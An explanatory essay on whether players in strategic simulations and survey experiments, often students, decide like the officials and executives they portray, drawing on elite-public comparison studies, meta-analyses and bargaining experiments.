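# Do the players in strategic simulations behave like the people they portray?

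## What would it mean for players to be representative?

In one common kind of crisis simulation, a graduate student plays the president of the United States. A rival state has shot down an American aircraft, two classmates playing the defence secretary and the national security adviser disagree about the response, and the student has twenty minutes to decide whether to order a strike. If the organisers report the decision as evidence of what a president would do, they assume that the student decided roughly as a president would have in the same situation. Players are representative to the degree that this assumption is true.

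The student comes from a player pool, the set of people from which a game's organizers recruit players. A pool might be a master's course, a think tank's mailing list, an online panel, or a group of retired generals. The president is the portrayed person, the official or executive whose role the player takes.

Strategic simulations differ in how much they require of their players. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, define a wargame by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that limit what they may do, and outcomes that follow from their choices. By this definition, a wargame need not involve war. A tabletop exercise is a looser format in which players discuss a scenario in assigned roles, often without an opponent. Britain's defence wargaming hub, DEWH, places both on a single spectrum, from facilitated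 discussion to the full adversarial wargame. In a survey experiment, each respondent reads a short scenario and picks an answer, and the researchers randomly vary some detail of what people read. Thomas (2022), in *The Advent of Survey Experiments in Politics and International Relations*, says the method is attractive because it combines causal estimates with results that generalise to a wider population. But that population is usually the adult public, very few of whom have ever advised on a military strike.

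The obvious remedy is to recruit elites, meaning people who hold or have held posts with real decision-making power, though studies define the group differently. Elites are a small population by definition, as Vis and Stolwijk (2020) point out in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, so a study quickly runs short of participants. According to Hafner-Burton's *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, office-holders are also busy and wary of disclosing sensitive information, and many may not accept the payments or gift cards that researchers normally offer. Taking time away from their duties also raises an ethical question. Her team wanted members of Congress and their senior staff, trade negotiators, senior civil servants and company executives. It took almost two years of requests to personal contacts, and then to those contacts' peers, to find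 just over a hundred. Most researchers settle for a convenience sample, meaning participants who are easy to recruit, such as students or online workers.

### Why a player may decide differently

Suppose the student orders the strike when a real president would not have. This difference could have at least four causes, which need different remedies.

One difference is in the makeup of the group. People in a seminar and people in a cabinet differ in age, sex, education, party and similar traits, any of which might affect decisions about the use of force. This difference is the easiest of the four to correct. If older players are more cautious, and the pool includes at least some of them, an analyst can give their decisions more weight so that the pool resembles the group it represents.

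Experience is harder to correct for, because weighting cannot add people who are missing from the pool. Someone who has been through real crises may know which intelligence to distrust, or how long it takes to carry out an order. Hafner-Burton argues that many participants in convenience samples lack the background to put themselves in an expert's place. They will still answer questions about a scenario they only half understand, but it is doubtful that their answers reveal much about anyone else.

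Players also lack the incentives and accountability of office. A president who orders a strike must answer for it to Congress, voters, allies and the families of the dead, while a student playing the president answers to the organiser in the debrief. Recruiting better players does not restore these pressures, because they come with the post. A former defence secretary who plays a defence secretary brings the experience but faces none of the consequences. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues count two features among the strengths of wargames: elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than survey samples do, and players must live with the results of their choices. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, accepts that this may make wargames more lifelike than surveys, but doubts that it makes them lifelike enough. When the scenario involves destroyed cities and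 millions of deaths, it remains a leap to suppose that players think as policymakers would under that strain.

The last source of difference is selection, which means that some kinds of people are more likely than others to be invited to a game or to choose to join it. Students who volunteer for a weekend wargame may be keener on military solutions than their classmates, or better informed. Selection can distort an elite sample just as easily, since the officials who answer a researcher's email may be the curious and the recently retired. Selection matters a lot for games about the future of AI because many of their players already have firm views on the subject.

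A single comparison between students and officials can't show which of the differences between the groups affect their decisions. In an experiment on counterterrorism decisions, Mintz and colleagues (2006) found that students and military officers differed on average in what they chose and how they chose it, and concluded that student samples are often inappropriate. The political scientists James Druckman and Cindy Kam, who defend the use of student subjects, thought this conclusion premature. Mintz and colleagues could only speculate about whether expertise, age, accountability or gender had caused the difference, so it isn't known whether it would recur with other students or another decision.

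### Levels and effects

The question "Do the students decide like officials?" is ambiguous because the two groups can differ in two ways. They may choose a strike at different rates, which is a level difference, or a change in the situation may shift their choices by different amounts, which is an effect difference.

Measuring an effect difference takes four numbers. Let E be the share of elites who choose the strike and P the share of the public, or of whichever non-elite group the study uses. A subscript of 1 marks people who received some treatment, such as an extra piece of intelligence, and 0 marks people who did not. The effect difference is

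(E₁ − E₀) − (P₁ − P₀).

In an invented experiment, the treatment is a warning that the rival will probably retaliate. It cuts support for a strike from 50% to 30% among students and from 35% to 15% among officials. Support is 15 points higher among students with or without the warning, so the level difference is 15 points. The warning lowers support by 20 points in both groups, so the effect difference is zero. A researcher could use the students to learn how much the warning changes officials' support, but would overestimate officials' support after the warning as 30% instead of 15%.

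The reverse can also happen. If instead 30% of the invented officials favoured a strike with or without the warning, perhaps because they already assumed the rival would retaliate, then students and officials who read the warning would favour a strike at the same rate. But the warning would have changed support by 20 points among students and not at all among officials.

| Invented figures | No warning | Warning | Effect of warning |
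|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Officials, original example | 35% | 15% | −20 points |
| Officials who expected retaliation | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The effects in the original example are equal in percentage points but not in proportion, since the warning removed two-fifths of the students' support and four-sevenths of the officials'. The estimated difference between the effects is also imprecise when there are few officials. With 200 students and 50 officials in each condition, its 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, nearly the size of the effect under study. Recruiting a hundred officials took Hafner-Burton two years, and that number would fill only the two conditions for officials.

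A paired experiment yields all four numbers by running the same experiment on an elite sample and a non-elite sample. Tyson's *Sign congruence external validity and replication* shows formally that comparing the results of two studies can be informative about external validity only if they have essentially the same research design. Otherwise, a difference between students and officials may only reflect a difference between the two questionnaires.

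Most wargames and tabletop exercises have no control condition. Everybody plays one scenario, and the organisers report levels, such as that the president struck or that four teams in six did. Tecott notes that researchers can run "treatment" and "control" games that differ in a single feature, but a game may occupy thirty people for a day and yield one decision, and few organisers can run enough repetitions. So even good evidence of similar effects does not establish that the levels reported from an ordinary game are accurate. If a hundred paired experiments found that warnings affect students and officials identically, a student game might still overstate the chance of a strike by half.

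### Who, what, how and where

Social scientists treat these problems as part of external validity, the question of how far a finding holds beyond the study that produced it. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides the question into validity across people, treatments, outcomes and settings. A simulation with a student as president can fail on all four. The player is a student, the treatment is a typed paragraph instead of a stream of conflicting reports, the outcome is a declared choice instead of an order to real aircraft, and the setting is a classroom with no Congress and no next election. Replacing the students with officials fixes only the mismatch in people.

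Egami and Hartman also argue that a study can be valid only for a specified target. A wargame might be meant to show what a particular president would do next month, what American presidents tend to do, or what leaders in general do under threat. A pool of players that works for the last target could be useless for the first, because a figure such as 15% describes a group of officials and doesn't show which of them holds the office.

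Their conditions for generalising across people apply to both composition and selection. An analyst can generalise an effect from a sample to a target population if, among people with the same measured traits, joining the study is unrelated to how strongly the treatment affects them. The condition fails when an unmeasured trait influences both who joins and how they respond. If a taste for risk draws students to the wargame and also makes them less responsive to warnings, adjusting for age and party won't remove the error.

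They also distinguish between traits that vary within the sample and traits that don't, which shows why holding office is so hard to account for. If a trait varies, they treat it as a matter of people, and the analyst can adjust for it. If it doesn't, they treat it as a matter of setting, and the analyst must extrapolate the result to conditions outside the study. When all the players are students, none of them holds office, so no comparison among them can show what holding it would change.

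### The dispute over student subjects

Psychologists argued about whether their subjects were representative long before wargamers did. In *College Sophomores in the Laboratory*, David Sears (1986) objected that social psychology had built its picture of human nature on a "narrow data base" of undergraduates. He argued that students have less settled attitudes than older adults and are easier to persuade, so experiments on them will tend to exaggerate how readily people change their minds. The article became a standard citation for reviewers who distrusted student samples. From 1990 to 2006, about a quarter of the experimental articles in general political science journals used student subjects, as did over 70% of those in more specialised journals.

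Those counts appear in the best-known reply, Druckman and Kam's *Students as Experimental Participants* (2009), which became a handbook chapter in 2011. They observe that Sears's case was conceptual and offered no direct evidence that student samples mislead. They argue from the purpose of an experiment, which is to estimate the effect of a treatment. If the effect is the same for everyone, any sample will recover it, however unusual its members. A student sample can mislead only when some trait changes the size of the effect and the students differ from the target population on that trait.

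Druckman and Kam illustrate this with a simulation in which a persuasive message shifts opinion by 5 − 5Z units, where Z measures how settled a person's attitudes are. The effect therefore falls from 5 units among people with wholly unsettled attitudes (Z = 0) to nothing among those with fully settled ones (Z = 1). In a "student" sample, with 90% of people at 0 and 10% at 1, the average effect is 4.5. A random sample centred on 0.5 gives 2.5, and a sample of party conventioneers, with the students' proportions reversed, gives 0.5. The largest average is nine times the smallest, which is what Sears feared. But when the analysis also estimates how the effect changes with Z, all three samples recover the true values on average, even a student sample of 200 with only 20 people whose attitudes are settled.

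The correction works only if someone has thought of the trait and measured it, and if the trait varies at least a little within the sample. Druckman and Kam state the second condition and say it rarely fails. They may well be right for opinions about welfare or party cues. They compared college students with the rest of the American public in a 2006 survey and found no detectable difference in partisanship, ideology, social trust or several other political attitudes, though the students did differ in political knowledge and in where they got their news.

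To apply the same invented line to presidents, suppose Z stands for experience of high office instead of settled attitudes. Every student is at 0, so the student experiment gives an effect of 5. Every president is at 1, where there is no effect, and no reanalysis of the student data could reveal that. The survey comparison doesn't help either, because it compared students with the general public, not officials.

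The defence of student samples also doesn't extend to estimating how common or how strong something is in a population. Druckman and Kam separate causal inference from descriptive inference, and concede that a student sample would be the wrong way to estimate how settled the public's attitudes are on average. Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, similarly argues that using students to describe a whole population is likely to be a problem, while using them to test a clear theoretical mechanism is safer. Reporting how often the presidents in a wargame struck is descriptive, so the defence doesn't cover it.

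Druckman and Kam put the burden of proof on critics of student samples. For claims about effects, that is a reasonable starting point, and paired experiments can test it. Joshua Kertzer has pooled many such experiments in a meta-analysis. For claims about levels, the burden is on the organisers, who need some reason to think their players would strike, or hold back, about as often as the people they portray.

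## How often do officials and the public respond differently to the same experiment?

Officials and the public rarely respond differently to the same experiment, according to the main attempt to count. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer gathered 162 comparisons in which elites and non-elites took the same experiment. The treatment's effect differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of them, or 11.7%. But many of these comparisons could have detected only a very large difference. When two other researchers looked only at treatments that had clearly affected the public, the share rose to 43%.

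### Kertzer's 162 comparisons

Kertzer's study is a meta-analysis, a statistical analysis of the results of 26 earlier studies on subjects from lobbying and newspaper opinion pieces to foreign crises. He included studies that randomly assigned treatments and ran the same experiment on political elites and on either the general public or a convenience sample. He defined elites as current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and people in similar positions. Many of the studies provided several comparisons because they had more than one treatment or outcome.

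For each comparison Kertzer calculated the effect difference between the two groups, and left level differences aside.

The effect difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 162 comparisons, or 24%. Some of those 39 are probably false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, one test in twenty is significant when there is no real difference, so 162 tests would produce about eight significant results even if elites and the public always responded alike. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

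The procedure uses the p-value of each test, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q,

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate. Every result from rank 1 to rank k then counts as significant. With 162 tests and the customary q of 5%, the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.0003, while the nineteenth has to fall below only 0.0059. Nineteen of Kertzer's comparisons survived, and on average about one in a set of that size would be a false alarm.

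Reducing false alarms also means missing more real differences. Chance would explain about eight of the original 39 differences, which leaves about 31 real ones, or 19% of all the comparisons, though nobody can tell which 31. The 11.7% figure includes only comparisons in which a difference is well established, so the share in which one exists is probably higher.

### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

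How much higher depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it is there. Suppose a paired experiment asks whether to order a strike, and puts 100 elites and 1,000 citizens in each of its two conditions. If about half of each group favours a strike, the standard error of the effect difference is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100 + 0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.074,

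or 7.4 percentage points. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. At the 5% threshold, that requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 21 points.

Suppose that a warning lowers citizens' support for the strike by 10 points and has no effect on officials. This difference would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use citizens as stand-ins for officials, but the researchers would miss it nearly three times in four. If they used the threshold of about 0.006 that applied to Kertzer's nineteenth result, they would miss it more than nine times in ten.

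Recruiting more citizens would barely make the estimate more precise, because the small elite sample causes about 91% of the variance. Even with unlimited citizens, the standard error would fall only from 7.4 points to 7.1. Detecting the 10-point difference with 80% power would require about 650 elites in each condition, or 1,300 altogether, which is more than ten times as many as Hafner-Burton recruited.

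To show that two groups respond alike, a researcher has to choose in advance a margin within which a difference wouldn't matter, perhaps five points, and then show that all plausible values of the difference lie within it. In the example, even an estimated difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −15 to +15 points.

### What the replication found

Eric Guntermann and Gabriel Lenz, political scientists at Berkeley, suspected that low statistical power explained part of Kertzer's result. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average power of political science studies was 11%. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (2022), they read all 26 studies and reran the comparison under a preregistered plan.

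Guntermann and Lenz first removed 23 of the 162 comparisons because they thought these did not belong. Twelve came from an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces, in which the original researchers had measured views on unrelated issues because they expected no effect. Others concerned what people thought of a questionnaire. The share of comparisons in which officials and the public responded differently stayed at 12%. Guntermann and Lenz then combined similar treatments within the same study to gain statistical power, which left 90 comparisons and raised the share to 23%. They judged that Kertzer's claim still held after both changes.

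Guntermann and Lenz's more serious doubt was whether the treatments had done anything. People often skim surveys, and a paragraph that nobody takes in will affect neither elites nor the public. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. The two groups differed in 7% of cases where neither responded significantly, compared with 63% of cases where both did.

| Comparisons included by Guntermann and Lenz | Number | Significantly different after correction |
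|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 12% |
| Without placebos and similar cases | 139 | 12% |
| Similar treatments combined | 90 | 23% |
| Elite sample larger than 50 | 69 | 26% |
| Researchers checked that the treatment had registered | 13 | 46% |
| Treatment significantly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Treatment significantly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

The last figure is probably too high. With 100 elites in each condition, an effect on elites has to reach about 14 points to be significant. Choosing only the significant effects therefore favours studies in which chance exaggerated the elites' response, which also exaggerates their gap with the public. The 43% should be less biased because public samples are usually larger, but it is only 12 of 28 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz think the numbers are too small for strong conclusions, and call for more experiments whose treatments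 demonstrably work.

Still, 43% seems a better guide than 12% for someone designing a simulation, because designers build scenarios around events they expect to change decisions, such as an attack or an ultimatum. Knowing that a detail affects neither officials nor students is of little use to them.

Some of the exceptions matter. In one of the 26 studies, by Steven Rosenzweig, members of the public expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, whereas elites, if anything, thought that such support might help a candidate. That belief could easily decide the outcome of a game about a contested election.

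### Do elites hold different opinions?

In a second analysis, Kertzer compared elite and public opinions without any experimental treatment, using American surveys from 1975 to 2018. In twelve waves, 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered 1,504 matched questions. For each wave, he calculated the correlation between elite and public support across the questions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986.

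When Kertzer adjusted for the demographic differences between the two groups, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, so the one for 2016 must have at least doubled. He concluded that many gaps in attitudes come from the groups' demographic makeup, and that political scientists had been too quick to attribute them to elites' expertise. *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a Marginal Revolution blog post on an early version of the paper, said more bluntly that elites are arguing from their class and demographic biases, and that this lowers the value of expertise.

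That conclusion goes further than the surveys support. Experience ought to help most with practical matters such as how long an order takes to reach a ship, and a respondent can have a view on foreign aid without knowing such things. Some demographic traits are also correlated with expertise. People with more education tend to know more about foreign policy, so adjusting for education may remove some of the effect of knowledge along with the effect of background.

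The result is still encouraging for organisers. A seminar of 24-year-olds may hold very different opinions from a cabinet, but recruiting older players with a suitable mix of political parties and degrees might close much of that gap.

As another check, Guntermann and Lenz compared the average answers of elites and non-elites who had received no treatment in the 26 studies, which covered much more than foreign policy. The correlation was 0.87 without any demographic adjustment.

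Even when the responses of officials and the public are highly correlated, their levels of support can differ. Suppose that 30%, 50% and 70% of the public support three different military actions, and that 10%, 30% and 50% of officials do. The correlation is 1, but support among officials is 20 percentage points lower for every action. If student players answered like the public, an organiser could use them to identify which of the three actions is most popular with officials, but would overestimate how often officials would choose it.

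### Five experiments on winning at any cost

Curtis Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, has since published five experiments on American politicians and the public. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram 2025) tested an old theory that elected officials are more committed to fair political competition than their voters are. Local officials gave more democratic answers than the public to abstract questions, such as whether a majority has a duty to respect the rights of the minority, but the officials may simply know better which answer sounds right.

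In three of the experiments, Bram therefore gave people concrete proposals that would entrench whichever party held power. One would let a governor appoint everyone on the committee that draws voting districts. Another would enlarge a local board and let its top official fill the new seats. Some respondents read that their own party was in control, while the others did not learn which party was. Someone who judges the proposal purely on principle should answer the same way in both cases.

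| Group | Respondents | Support, party not named | Support, own party in control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials | 486 | about 33 | about 50 | 17 |
| State legislators | 308 | 34 | 46 | 12 |
| Public | 1,012 | 44 | 56 | 11 |

These are average scores on a scale from 0, for strong opposition, to 100, for strong support. (The effect for the public is 11 because of rounding.) State legislators' support for the proposals was about 10 points lower than the public's in both conditions, but the prospect of a partisan advantage changed both groups' support by almost the same amount.

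The comparison of levels is rough, since the public rated all four proposals and each group of politicians rated only two. The public sample also consisted of volunteers from an online panel. Bram chose it to compare effects, which he considered less vulnerable to self-selection. The politicians were self-selected too, since only 5.4% of the state legislators he emailed took part and 3.7% of the local officials invited completed the survey.

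Local officials responded about six points more strongly to party advantage than the public did, but this difference could be due to chance. Bram's regression results allow a direct comparison among Democrats, where the gap is 5.6 points with a standard error of about 3.5.

The groups also differed in what they expected of other people. Both sets of politicians guessed that about 70% of their opponents would back such proposals, but they thought better of their own party. Local officials guessed 60% for their own side, and state legislators guessed just over half. The public was almost as cynical about its own party as about its opponents, guessing 62% and 64%. Many simulations require players to anticipate a rival, so this difference could affect play even when officials and the public have the same goals.

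In the other two experiments, each respondent had to choose between pairs of imaginary futures. These varied at random in who won the 2024 elections, how the state legislature changed election law, and how the respondent's pay changed. The election laws ranged from a harmless, non-binding cap on campaign volunteers to a ban on every opposition candidate in the state. Bram gave the task to 502 local officials and 1,004 members of the public.

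Local officials were 57 points more likely to choose a future if their party won both the presidency and Congress in it, while the public was only 34 points more likely to. Winning outweighed dislike of the ban for both groups, and the ban made the public just 8 points less likely to choose a future. Bram therefore stresses how similar the groups are, but a researcher who used the public's figure for winning to predict the officials' would underestimate it by 23 points.

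Part of that gap may come from the design. A 20% pay rise made the public 18 points more likely to choose a future, while the officials, many of whom earn little from their posts, hardly cared about pay. In a forced choice, people who ignore one feature give more weight to the rest. The officials may also be more partisan than the average voter, which would be another difference in the makeup of the two groups.

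### Nuclear threats and public opinion

Foreign policy experiments are closer to the typical wargame. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested how 117 members of the British Parliament and two samples of the British public respond to nuclear threats. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO countries against giving certain kinds of military help. Respondents read different versions of the threat. Some were vague, some explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons, and in some Russia had handed the launch to an automated system.

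Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. In all three samples, Schwartz and Horowitz also found some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more credible or effective, though the evidence was inconsistent. They had argued that automation would have this effect because a machine lacks a leader's reluctance to start a ruinous war.

One result did differ. Automating the system made members of the public significantly more likely to expect an accidental nuclear launch, but it had no significant effect on MPs. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not amount to a significant difference between them. The MPs may have shared the public's worry, because the sample was too small to detect any but a large effect. Even if the researchers had divided the 117 MPs between only two conditions, the standard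 error of the difference in a yes-or-no answer would have been about 9 percentage points, and they would usually have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

Elites may also be wrong about the public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the American public in seven paired surveys between 2004 and 2024. Across 24 questions, the elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was.

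Knowing more than real officials do can make a player less representative of them. In a game, for example, the president might have to decide whether voters will accept a costly commitment to an ally. A student who has read the polls may correctly judge that they will, while a real president's advisers may wrongly believe that they won't.

### But are these the right elites?

None of these samples consists of people who decide whether to start a war. Kertzer's definition of elites includes civil servants and former politicians. Bram's local officials come from places with as few as 1,000 residents, and a fifth of his state legislators sit in New Hampshire, which has 424 legislative seats. A town councillor may respond to a military crisis much as the neighbours do, but that tells us little about how a president who has spent years receiving intelligence briefings would respond. Presidents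 have also gone through a far harsher selection than town councillors, which may favour unusual ambition or tolerance of risk.

A defender of Kertzer could reply that some offices carry more power than others. If holding power changed how people respond, some of the change should appear below the highest offices, and state legislators should differ from the public more than local officials do. In Bram's data, the effect of party advantage was 17 points among local officials, 12 among state legislators and 11 among the public, so state legislators were closer to the public than local officials were. However, the two groups of politicians answered about different proposals, and the gaps are small enough to be noise.

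The reply also depends on the change being gradual. It may not be, if what matters is something only a few people ever do, such as deciding whether to believe a warning of a missile attack. In Egami and Hartman's terms, heads of government lie outside the range of the samples, so any conclusion about them is an extrapolation, no matter how many mayors and legislators take part.

The objection is weaker for other roles. Most players in a typical crisis game portray ministers, advisers, legislators and military officers, and some of the elites Kertzer studied have held such posts. The evidence of similar responses therefore applies more directly to the student playing the national security adviser than to the one playing the president.

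Even a sample of real presidents would not fully answer the question, because people don't face the pressures of office while filling in a questionnaire about Estonia.

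## In what ways do experienced officials and executives decide differently from students?

In experiments, experienced officials and executives usually think further ahead than students. They demand more when they bargain, and some professionals trust one another more than students do. But experience does not reliably remove biases. A change of wording sways politicians about as much as it sways voters, and professional traders were more prone than students to a well-known mistake about risk.

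### What experience might change

*The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) surveyed research on 18 traits that could affect political decisions and found some evidence that six vary with experience. Experienced people seem less averse to losses and more overconfident. They also seem to plan through more rounds of a repeated game, anticipate other players better, choose better rules of thumb when information is complex, and cooperate more. The survey found no evidence either way for most of the other traits.

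Much of the supposed advantage of experience comes from recognising familiar situations. An experienced doctor with a routine case uses a few rules to find the pattern in the symptoms. A novice considers many diagnoses and takes longer, without getting a better result for the patient. A minister who has handled several crises may likewise recognise quickly what kind of crisis a new one is, or may wrongly think it resembles an earlier one.

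This kind of skill is narrow. World-class players of the board game Go easily beat novices at it but only slightly outperform them at a closely related game on the same board. By the same logic, a senator with thirty years' experience in farm policy may be little better prepared for a missile crisis than a graduate student.

Real office-holders can be novices too. Hafner-Burton and colleagues rated the experience of senior American officials during two crises with North Korea. In the 2002 dispute over a secret uranium programme, they classed George W. Bush, Donald Rumsfeld, Condoleezza Rice and Colin Powell as novices on the subject. By the time of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, those still in office had been through a crisis with the country, and the researchers argue that these officials signalled their resolve more effectively. Two crises are weak evidence for this, because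 the war in Iraq had also changed what the United States could credibly threaten. But the ratings show that a veteran diplomat could be a poor choice to play a president in the second year of a first term.

### Bargaining over a fixed sum

The most detailed comparison of officials and students uses the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment in which two players divide $100. One player, the proposer, offers part of the money to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

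If the proposer offers $20 of the $100, accepting gives the responder $20 and the proposer $80, while refusing leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, because $1 is more than nothing. A proposer who expected this would offer $1 and keep $99. Real players seldom behave like that. In many societies proposers often offer half, and responders usually reject offers below a quarter.

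In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) gave the game to 102 elites, whom they defined as people in top positions in politics, large companies and organisations that shape policy. Sixty-seven came from government, including former members of the House of Representatives. Another 27 were senior company strategists, and eight worked for think tanks or campaign groups. The elites had an average of 21 years' experience. The comparison groups were 132 students and 1,007 workers from an online labour market.

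Everyone played as both proposer and responder, each time against an anonymous member of their own group. Responders named in advance the lowest offer they would take. If the proposer offers P dollars and the responder's minimum is Q, the proposer and the responder receive

(100 − P, P) if P ≥ Q, and (0, 0) if P < Q.

| Average | Students | Online workers | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer as proposer | $39 | $43 | $43 |
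| Minimum as responder | $25 | $27 | $31 |

Elites offered more than students and also demanded more. A responder with the students' average minimum would accept an offer of $28, while one with the elites' average minimum would give up the $28 to deny the proposer $72. The online workers offered as much as the elites did, so elites differed from both other groups only in demanding more.

The gap of about $6 between elites and students is small compared with the variation within each group. The standard errors reported by LeVeck and colleagues imply a standard deviation of roughly $17 in individual demands. If demands followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite would demand more than a randomly chosen student only about 60% of the time. In a game with a single president, the outcome would therefore depend more on which student played the role than on the average difference between students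 and officials.

LeVeck and colleagues expected people to demand less if they thought harder about what a proposer might offer or cared more about future money, and this held among both elites and students. The elites were more strategic and more patient than the students, yet they demanded about $6 more. When LeVeck and colleagues adjusted for both traits in the study's appendix, the gap grew to about $11.

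The researchers' preferred explanation is experience. Among elites, those with more years in their field demanded more. Older elites also had longer careers, so age could have produced the same pattern, but a comparison with online workers makes that less likely. The appendix's regressions predict that a 60-year-old elite would demand about $13 more than a 35-year-old, while the same age difference among online workers adds only about $2.

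It is less clear whether people learn to hold out for more through years of negotiating, or whether those who already do so are more likely to rise to senior positions. Some training might make students more like officials if the habit is learned, but otherwise organisers would have to look for students who already bargain hard.

*Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, interpreted the result as a concern for fairness. High offers fit that interpretation, but high demands could also come from pride, spite or a habit of looking tough. LeVeck and colleagues themselves cite research that found no link between rejecting low offers and generosity in other games. This matters to a game designer because a fair-minded president and a proud one might both reject a bad deal but would respond differently to a good deal.

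The stakes were also tiny. The researchers picked one game at random and paid only its two players, so the average participant stood to win about a dollar at most, and refusing a low offer on principle cost almost nothing. Other research suggests that the amount of money makes little difference in ultimatum games, but those studies varied only the money, so their results may not apply to a diplomat whose rejection of a treaty could lead to war.

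How politicians bargain also depends on who the other player is. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) had 1,109 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play the game for a hypothetical 1,000 euros, dollars or francs. They didn't use real money because paying politicians is ethically doubtful and in some places possibly illegal. The researchers randomly varied whether the other player was a colleague or a citizen, and whether that person belonged to or supported the politician's own party or an opposing one.

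In a study by Sheffer and colleagues, politicians offered more to their own side and demanded less from it. This favouritism was about twice as strong when they dealt with citizens as when they dealt with fellow politicians, perhaps because legislators have to work with their opponents after the vote. Students have no such working relationships, so a student who plays a party leader may treat the opposition leader more as a politician would treat a hostile voter than a colleague. The study had no comparison group of non-politicians, so only a paired experiment with politicians and students could confirm this.

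### Trusting a counterpart

A trust game comes closer to measuring cooperation. The first player passes some money to the second, the organisers multiply it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player passes $10 and the organisers triple it, returning $15 leaves both better off, but the second player can keep all $30.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe a version of the trust game that Hedinger and Goette ran with Swiss airline pilots and university students. Pilots who knew they were playing with other pilots passed more money and got a larger share back. Trust was lower when pilots played with students or students played with each other. The pilots' greater trust therefore depended on playing with a colleague, and was not a general tendency to trust people.

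Chief executives trusted one another more than students did. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (2004), Ernst Fehr and John List ran a trust game with executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry and with students. The executives passed more money and returned more, so they earned more in total.

In part of the experiment, the first player could also threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. In both groups, partners returned the least when they faced the threat and the most when the first player could have made it but chose not to. Most executives and most students still made the threat, though executives did so less often. Someone who studied only students would therefore have correctly concluded that the threat backfires among executives, but would have underestimated how much executives trust each other.

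These results concern people with something in common, so they are more relevant to scenes inside a cabinet room, where students who met that morning play officials who have worked together for years. They are not evidence that a foreign minister trusts a hostile state's foreign minister more than a student would.

### Patience and thinking ahead

LeVeck and colleagues measured patience by offering 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days. On average, elites chose to wait about 10 times, students between six and seven times, and online workers between four and five. Patience may also affect policy preferences. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues found in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* that patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many member countries.

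Elected politicians were no more patient than the public when the money wasn't their own. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, asked politicians and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel to choose between funding a community centre with $10 million in six months or a larger budget in two years. On average, politicians would wait for a budget of at least $14.3 million and citizens for at least $14.6 million, a difference well within the margin of error.

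These averages leave out people whose answers were inconsistent, such as those who would wait for $12 million but not for $14 million. They made up about 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens, according to the study's appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. Politicians may reason more carefully about budgets, or they may have been more attentive because they answered during an interview, while the citizens answered an online survey.

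LeVeck and colleagues measured strategic reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. People who give it no thought pick at random and average 50. Someone who expects the others to do that will pick 33, and someone who expects the others to pick 33 will pick 22. Across six versions of the game, 53% of students picked more or less at random, compared with 22% of elites. Elites were also more likely to think two steps ahead, though only 18% did, compared with 7% of students.

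So elites were much less likely to ignore the other players, but few were master strategists. Training in game theory may matter more here than executive experience. Hafner-Burton and colleagues mention a similar experiment with Caltech undergraduates, economics doctoral students, the university's trustees, and 20 chief executives, company presidents and board chairmen. People trained in game theory came about one step closer to the theoretical solution. If that is right, an economics student might anticipate an opponent better than most cabinet ministers do, and so portray a minister inaccurately.

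People draw more on their experience in familiar situations. In *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), David Cooper, John Kagel, Wei Lo and Qing Liang Gu studied a problem from China's planned economy. A factory that produces as much as it can this year reveals its capacity, and planners will set it a higher target next year, so a productive factory may do better by holding back. The researchers presented this problem as a game to Chinese students and to managers who had dealt with such targets at work.

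Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that the managers played more strategically than the students, and that their advantage was largest when the decisions most resembled their own jobs. The managers also did better when the instructions referred to factories and planners than when the same game was described in abstract terms, while the wording made little difference to the students. An abstract laboratory game may therefore understate what experience adds in a realistic simulation.

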